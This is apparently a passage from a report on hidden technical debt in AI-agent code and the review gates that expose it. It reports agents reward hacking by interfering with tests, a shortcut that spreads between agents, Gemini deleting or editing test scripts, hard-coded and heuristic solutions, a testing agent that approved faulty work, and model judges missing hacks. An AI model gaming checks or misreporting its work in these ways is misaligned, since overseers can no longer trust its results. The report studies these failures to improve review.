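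SlopCodeBench also shows signs of the failures that Pan and colleagues emphasise. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1 per cent of checkpoints, but passed all the new and old tests at only 14.8 per cent. So at nearly half of the checkpoints where it passed all the new tests, it failed at least one test from an earlier stage.

On the other hand, SWE-Maintain was unlikely to find much code debt, because its sequences are short. The typical project has about 1,700 lines, and the developers' typical change affected 17. If the agent's changes are about as large, it has contributed around 34 lines by the start of the third task, or 2 per cent of a program whose other parts were nearly all designed by people. Two changes of that size could easily leave a test failing, but could hardly make a sound program difficult to understand. In SlopCodeBench, the agent wrote all the code and had up to eight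 checkpoints to complicate it.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether features of the agents' earlier changes, such as their length, their complexity and how much other code depended on them, predicted failure on the next task. None did. But only 36 tasks succeeded when started from the developers' code and failed when started from the agent's, so the analysis could have missed all but large effects.

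One example shows how debt can hide in code that passes its tests. An agent had to make a scheduling library, parse_crontab, work with Python 3, which had removed the function `xrange`. The library's developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code added later in the project's real history relied on the developers' replacement, and when the agent came to the third task, 8 of the 10 tests failed in its version.

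The example is slightly unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the later code were working from the developers' version. A project maintained only by the agent might never have used the missing name. Still, many projects mix code by agents and people, and someone who relies on a sensible general fix will have trouble if the agent made only a local one.

The evidence therefore supports giving priority to inherited failures, at least over the first few stages. It doesn't support the further claim in Pan and colleagues' paper that protecting later maintenance does not require reviewing agent code for "style or structural drift". Testing that claim would require a similar comparison over ten or twenty stages, in a program that the agent had largely written. People also have to read and change this code, and SWE-Maintain didn't measure how long that took them.

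### What happens after real teams adopt agents?

Field studies cover longer periods and include human programmers. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, to similar projects that had not. Development sped up significantly only in the first two months. Warnings from automated code analysis rose by 30 per cent and code complexity by 42 per cent, and both increases lasted.

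Speed may have dropped back because the more complex code slowed people down, as Cunningham's idea of interest would predict. The timing alone does not prove this, because teams may also have tried the tool enthusiastically for two months and then used it less, while the code they had added remained.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) extended the comparison to agents that work more independently. Its results depended on whether a project had used AI tools before:

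| Change after adopting agents | Agents were the first AI tool | Project already used an AI code editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity rose but the amount of new code did not, so a larger volume of code cannot be the whole explanation. Duplication showed no clear rise, unlike in SlopCodeBench, perhaps because people review and tidy the code before accepting it.

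Written guidance for agents seems to reduce the problem without removing it. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared projects by how well they had organised their instruction files for AI tools. After the projects adopted agents, complexity and warnings rose 1.7 to 2.0 times as much in the less organised group as in the better-organised group, where complexity still rose by 27 per cent. The better-organised teams may also have used more capable models, which could explain part of the difference.

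All three studies found that complexity rises after teams adopt these tools. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* also found that agents' code was harder to follow than human developers' code, even when it resolved the issue. None of these figures shows how many old features stopped working.

### Can a shortcut outlive the agent that introduced it?

An agent that reads earlier code may copy that code's methods into unrelated work, so a shortcut can spread between agents without anyone intending it.

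In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models in a setting where programs could pass by interfering with the tests, until the models learned to write such programs. They then showed these models' passing programs to other agents as reference material for different tasks. Some agents almost never copied the shortcut, while others used it in most of their submissions. More capable models were not reliably safer. Several leading models copied it often, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

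The researchers also formed chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing work, and only the first saw the original source. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally made the shortcut less common. On hard tasks, where agents produced fewer honest solutions to copy, the shortcut persisted in several chains and sometimes became more common. In one set of chains, the code also gained more persuasive justifications for the shortcut as it passed between agents, and these could mislead a reviewer as easily as another agent.

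The setting was deliberately unfavourable. The researchers had trained the first agents until they cheated, used a test system with known weaknesses and passed on every program it accepted. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often shortcuts spread on ordinary projects, but they show that inherited code can affect work that never calls it. If the builder of the tax stage reads an importer with hard-coded answers and copies the trick, replacing the importer later will not remove it from the tax stage.

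Reviewing the code before passing it on reduced the number of shortcuts, whether the reviewer was the agent that wrote it or a separate agent. Hu and colleagues found that the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

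## Which gates bring hidden debt to light, and what do they cost?

SWE-Maintain found that agents seldom repair faults they inherit, so reviewers who want to find hidden debt early need a gate that exposes it. Gates differ in what they reveal and how much expert time they take.

| Gate | What it can expose | What gets past it | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests that combine features | Parts that work only separately | Shortcuts that happen to give the right answers | Mostly once, to write the tests |
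| Rerunning all earlier tests | Damage done by later stages | Anything the earlier tests never covered | Very little |
| Expert reading | Poor structure, missing or unused parts | Faults that are hard to see in the code | Hours at every gate |
| Review by another model | Crude shortcuts, such as stored answers | Shortcuts that look like ordinary weak code | Some, to adjust it and check its findings |
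| Required list of stubs and open problems | Gaps the builder knows about | Gaps the builder has not noticed | Minutes at every gate |
| Riskiest part first | A design that cannot handle the hard cases | Risks that nobody thought of | Mostly at the start |
| Inspection before later work | Faults in parts that other stages will use | Faults that appear only in use | Hours, on a few parts |

### Tests that combine features

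A credit note in euros tests two features of the invoice importer at once, so it shows if the importer can handle them only separately. If the reviewer withholds the file, the builder cannot write a special case for it.

Held-out tests help less when they are of the same kind as the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard problems from programming contests, holding back a random 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible cases but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, and three relied on heuristics, such as solving small inputs properly and always answering zero for large ones. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

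The held-out cases were good at catching hard-coded answers. But three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed every test, because neither set contained enough of the inputs on which they fail.

A reviewer could instead show the builder the combined tests as an incentive to make the features work together. Zhao and colleagues tried this in SpecBench by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite, first simpler ones and then some about as hard as the held-out tests. They measured the gap against the same held-out suite throughout. The added tests cut the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, but the gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

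Their explanation is that extra tests help an agent that could have built the combination but had no reason to. If the combination is too hard for the agent, more tests only add conflicting demands on code that is already difficult to change.

The figures for single tasks are not very reliable, though. The database task has so few held-out tests that three of them could account for the whole improvement. On the compiler task, the gap varied from 0 to 99 points between runs under one search procedure, so a rise of 25 points could be partly chance. The gap also shrinks if the agent merely fails some of the new visible tests, so a reviewer who tries this would also need to check the held-out pass rate.

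Most of the time goes into working out the right answers. Ten features make 45 pairs, so if a bookkeeper needs ten minutes per pair to prepare an invoice and calculate the correct figures, the set takes seven and a half hours. The firm can reuse the set at every later gate as long as the builder never sees it. When a test fails, the reviewer can tell the builder what is wrong, for example that foreign credit notes are incorrect, without handing over the file.

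### Rerunning every earlier test

Running the old tests again at each gate uses computer time but hardly any expert time. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is worth doing. Agents were given 20 long tasks, based on university assignments and real projects, that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. The agents kept over 98 per cent of the checks on earlier behaviour passing, but 12 to 30 per cent of attempts, depending on the agent, broke at least one.

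A gate that requires 95 per cent of the old tests to pass would let much of this damage through. The reviewer should require every old test to pass or ask for a reason for each exception. Some exceptions will be legitimate, because a new stage may deliberately change what an old one did. But if the builder alone decides which tests are out of date, the builder can label any broken feature an intended change.

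The reviewer also needs a copy of the tests that the builder cannot alter. In EvilGenie, Gemini deleted the test script in several runs, apparently to tidy up after its solution had passed, and in one run it edited the script.

Rerunning the three sample invoices will never reveal that the importer mishandles foreign credit notes. The test suite becomes more useful if somebody adds a test for each fault that surfaces, so that the same fault cannot return unnoticed.

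### What do experts find in work that passes its tests?

To judge how hard code will be to change, somebody has to read it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives an early measure of what human review finds in code that passes tests. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its work passed the developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed all the developers' tests, but none of these four included adequate tests of its own, three had inadequate documentation, and one had a fault in its core functionality. METR guessed that these four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the tasks.

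METR's staff did not maintain either project, and both projects have unusually high standards. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes) by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The main results cover patches that had already passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark.

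The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR counted a 68 per cent acceptance rate as a score of 100. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50. On this scale, models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. METR concludes that, even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the maintainers accepted only about a third to a half of those patches.

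The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not properly solve the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The share of acceptable patches hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many failures were now due to poor quality alone rather than failed tests. GPT-5 did considerably worse on quality than the Claude models.

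These results probably understate how well the agents would do in normal use. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch several times. METR also notes that newer models might do better. But it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

Expert review is an unreliable gate, since maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that other maintainers had once accepted. Some rejections of agents' patches must therefore also reflect taste, or standards that have changed since. An expert with little time should look first for missing or broken behaviour, because it most clearly harmed the next stage in SWE-Maintain.

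### Can another model do the reading?

A second model costs much less than an expert reviewer and can work well on short programs. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 judged whether each submission was a reward hack, given only the problem and the final code. On properly specified problems, it caught every known hack and raised one false alarm.

But the 12 known cases were too few to tell the better judges apart. Gabor and colleagues also had people check only the 27 submissions that looked suspicious, so a hack that nothing flagged would not have counted as a miss. They expect larger programs to be harder to judge, and they cite a METR evaluation on more complex tasks in which the judge missed 16.7 per cent of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of honest runs.

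*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports much weaker results with longer records. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 invented transcripts of coding sessions, 268 of which contain a hack. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it judged one transcript at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several. The higher figure is an average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest transcripts, although the paper describes it as the share of hacks found. Tossing a coin for each transcript in the full set would give an average F1 of about 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm but missed a large share of the hacks.

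The models were better at spotting altered tests than shortcuts that they could recognise only by understanding the purpose of the work. They often called a session honest because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, or because the agent had described its shortcut. Such a description turns hidden debt into declared debt only if the user understands what the agent is admitting.

The two benchmarks also differ in ways that favour EvilGenie's judges. Those judges assessed short contest solutions, and their instructions listed common ways to cheat. TRACE's models had to follow conversations of about 26 turns, without the list of hacks that the researchers had used to write them. The gain from comparing transcripts suggests that a reviewer could improve detection by having an agent attempt the same stage several times and asking the judge which attempt looks odd.

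A judge can also use the program as a customer would. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system in which one agent planned an application, another built it, and a third tested it by clicking through it in a browser. At first, the testing agent found real faults but argued that they were unimportant and approved the work anyway. The engineer who built the system went through several rounds of reading the testing agent's logs, finding where he disagreed and rewriting its instructions before he found its verdicts reasonable.

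Given a one-sentence request for a program to make video games, an agent working alone produced one whose game characters did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system, which included a planner and a testing agent, produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the testing agent rather than the planner. Some faults remained in features that the testing agent had not explored thoroughly.

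Asking the builder to criticise its own work is less dependable. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, agents paused whenever their visible score improved to consider whether they were exploiting the test. With this check, reward hacking fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on the graphics-chip tasks but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on a set of algorithm problems.

### A list of what is missing

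A builder who must hand over a list of stubs and open problems can no longer leave out a known gap by simply not mentioning it. Anthropic has used a strict version of this idea for agents that work over many sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a project staffed by engineers in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. (A harness is the software that runs a model and gives it tools and instructions.)

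A first agent lists every feature the program needs. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing at the start, according to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*. Later agents use a progress file and the version history to see what earlier sessions did, and work on one feature at a time. A feature that nobody has worked on stays on the list as unfinished, whereas in an ordinary handover it might not appear at all.

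A web summary of the post, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, adds that each entry includes steps for testing the feature from start to finish, and that the agent carries out these steps in a browser. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it by accident than a file of ordinary formatted text. A developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) stresses the start-up script, which makes sure every session begins with a working program. An agent that runs it will at least notice if the previous session left the program unable to start.

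Before each stage in Anthropic's later three-agent system, the builder proposed what it would build and how to check it, and the testing agent had to agree before any coding began. One stage, covering the game's level editor, had 27 criteria. Agreeing on the criteria in advance gives the builder less room to interpret them narrowly later.

A list can omit gaps that nobody has noticed, and it can also contain wrong entries, because an agent that updates its own list can mark a feature as done too early. A reviewer can catch some of these errors with little work by testing a few randomly chosen entries marked as done and searching the code for stubs and skipped tests. If any stub or skipped test is missing from the list, the reviewer can reject the whole stage, so that the builder is better off declaring a gap than leaving it out.

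### Hard parts first, and foundations before walls

In the 1980s, Barry Boehm proposed the spiral model, in which a project goes through repeated cycles. In each cycle, the team sets its objectives, compares ways of meeting them, and identifies the greatest risks. It then reduces those risks, perhaps with a prototype or a simulation, before building the next part. Each cycle ends with a review of the results and of the plan for the next one.

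Suppose the importer's ordinary layouts take ten days to build and foreign currency takes three. Foreign currency has a 40 per cent chance of requiring a different record format, and revising finished layouts to fit it would take five days. If the builder leaves currency until last, revision takes two days on average. If the builder starts with currency, no layouts need revising, but the firm waits three days longer for a version it can try.

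In LongCLI-Bench, most attempts stalled before 30 per cent completion. Feng and colleagues also found that agents improved more when people gave them a plan or guided their work than when the agents tried to correct themselves after seeing test results. Both findings support using experts' time near the start, although neither is a direct test of Boehm's method.

The method depends on knowing where the risks are, which Boehm recognised is difficult. He warned that inexperienced developers may specify the easy parts in great detail and leave the hard parts vague, so the project seems to make progress while it heads for disaster. A prototype can also pass a weak gate. For example, a prototype importer that reads one invoice in euros proves little if somebody typed in the exchange rate.

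Where a hard part cannot come first, the reviewer can still inspect it before other stages depend on it, just as construction contracts let an engineer inspect steel reinforcement before concrete covers it. In the invoice program, the reviewer would look closely at the record format and the currency code and leave the report layouts for later. The inspection should include tests the builder has not seen, because in SWE-Maintain, agents had no measurable disadvantage building on their own code when it had passed its hidden tests.

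An agent may finish the importer in an hour and then wait until the next morning for a person to read it. The firm can avoid some of this delay by giving the agent work that does not use the importer, such as designing the report pages. If all the remaining work depends on the importer, the agent has to wait for the review.

### Why might more gates not help?

Suppose a defect gets past the first gate, and each of five later gates has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, the defect survives all five with a probability of

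0.7⁵ = 0.17

But if all five gates run the same check on the same files, they all give the same result. The defect survives with a probability of 0.70, the same as with one gate.

Many projects will fall between these extremes. Suppose that half of all defects are of a kind the gates can detect, with a 60 per cent chance each time, and that none of the gates looks for the other half. Each gate still finds 30 per cent of defects at first, but the share that survives all five is

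0.5 × 0.4⁵ + 0.5 = 0.51

Almost all the defects that get past the gates are ones that no gate checks for. Adding a sixth gate of the same type would make no practical difference, but a single test of foreign credit notes might.

Using a different AI model for each review may not make the reviews independent. In TRACE, the three best models gave the same verdict 90.9 per cent of the time, while repeated runs of the same model agreed 90.1 per cent of the time. A second model would therefore have added little more than a second run of the first. Running tests, having an expert read the code and having a customer use the program are more likely to reveal different problems, because they draw on different evidence.

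Each extra gate also adds false alarms. If five independent gates each wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound work, about 41 per cent of sound work will fail at least one gate, and someone will then have to spend time confirming that nothing is wrong with it.

Repeating a check is still useful if the work has changed since the last run. Rerunning the importer tests will not reveal a fault they already missed, but it may well show that the tax stage has broken something.

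### When is an inspection worth the expert's time?

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the importer contains serious hidden debt, and an expert who inspects it has a 60 per cent chance of finding any that is there. The repair would take 5 hours now or 20 hours later. The inspection therefore saves an average of

0.3 × 0.6 × (20 − 5) = 2.7 hours

It pays for itself only if it takes less than 2.7 hours, assuming that the expert's time and the repairer's time cost the same.

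All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the available measurements are only a rough guide to realistic values. The nearest figure for the chance of debt comes from SWE-Maintain, where agents failed more than half of their first tasks. METR roughly estimated the repair time now at 26 minutes for small patches that had passed their tests. If such repairs took four times as long later and the two percentages stayed the same, an inspection would save only 14 minutes per patch.

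The chance of detection is harder to estimate. The reviews by METR's maintainers show how often experts object to a patch, but not how many real faults they overlook. METR also asked the maintainers to record how long each review took, but its article gives no average. The ratio of late to early repair costs is in dispute, and the small projects that Menzies and colleagues studied would support a ratio much lower than four.

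The calculation also assumes that the debt will eventually surface. If it might not, the average saving is

*pd*(*sL* + (1 − *s*)*H* − *N*)

where *p* is the chance of debt, *d* the chance that the inspection finds it, and *s* the chance that it would otherwise surface later. *N* and *L* are the costs of repairing it now and later, and *H* is the harm if nobody ever finds it, expressed in hours.

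| Assumptions | Average saving from inspection |
|---|---|
| Original example (debt always surfaces) | 2.7 hours |
| Chance of debt is 5% instead of 30% | 27 minutes |
| Late repair takes 8 hours instead of 20 | 32 minutes |
| Debt surfaces half the time, and other harm is ignored | 54 minutes |
| Debt surfaces half the time, and otherwise does harm worth 100 hours | 9.9 hours |

The 5 per cent case shows why a gate can stop being worthwhile as builders improve. When Anthropic's engineer moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, he stopped dividing the work into stages and had the testing agent check it once at the end. He found the check worth its cost only for work that the model could not yet do reliably alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the broader point that harnesses rely on assumptions about a model's weaknesses, and that these assumptions can go out of date. A firm could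 detect this by continuing to inspect a random sample of stages and recording how often it finds serious debt.

If a reviewer counts only repair hours, inspection looks less worthwhile when more of the debt stays hidden, because nobody spends time repairing debt that never surfaces. The saving falls from 2.7 hours to 54 minutes when half the debt stays hidden. But a customer who pays the wrong tax for years suffers a loss whether or not anyone traces it to the importer. If the firm counts that loss as 100 hours, it can justify spending more than a working day on the inspection.
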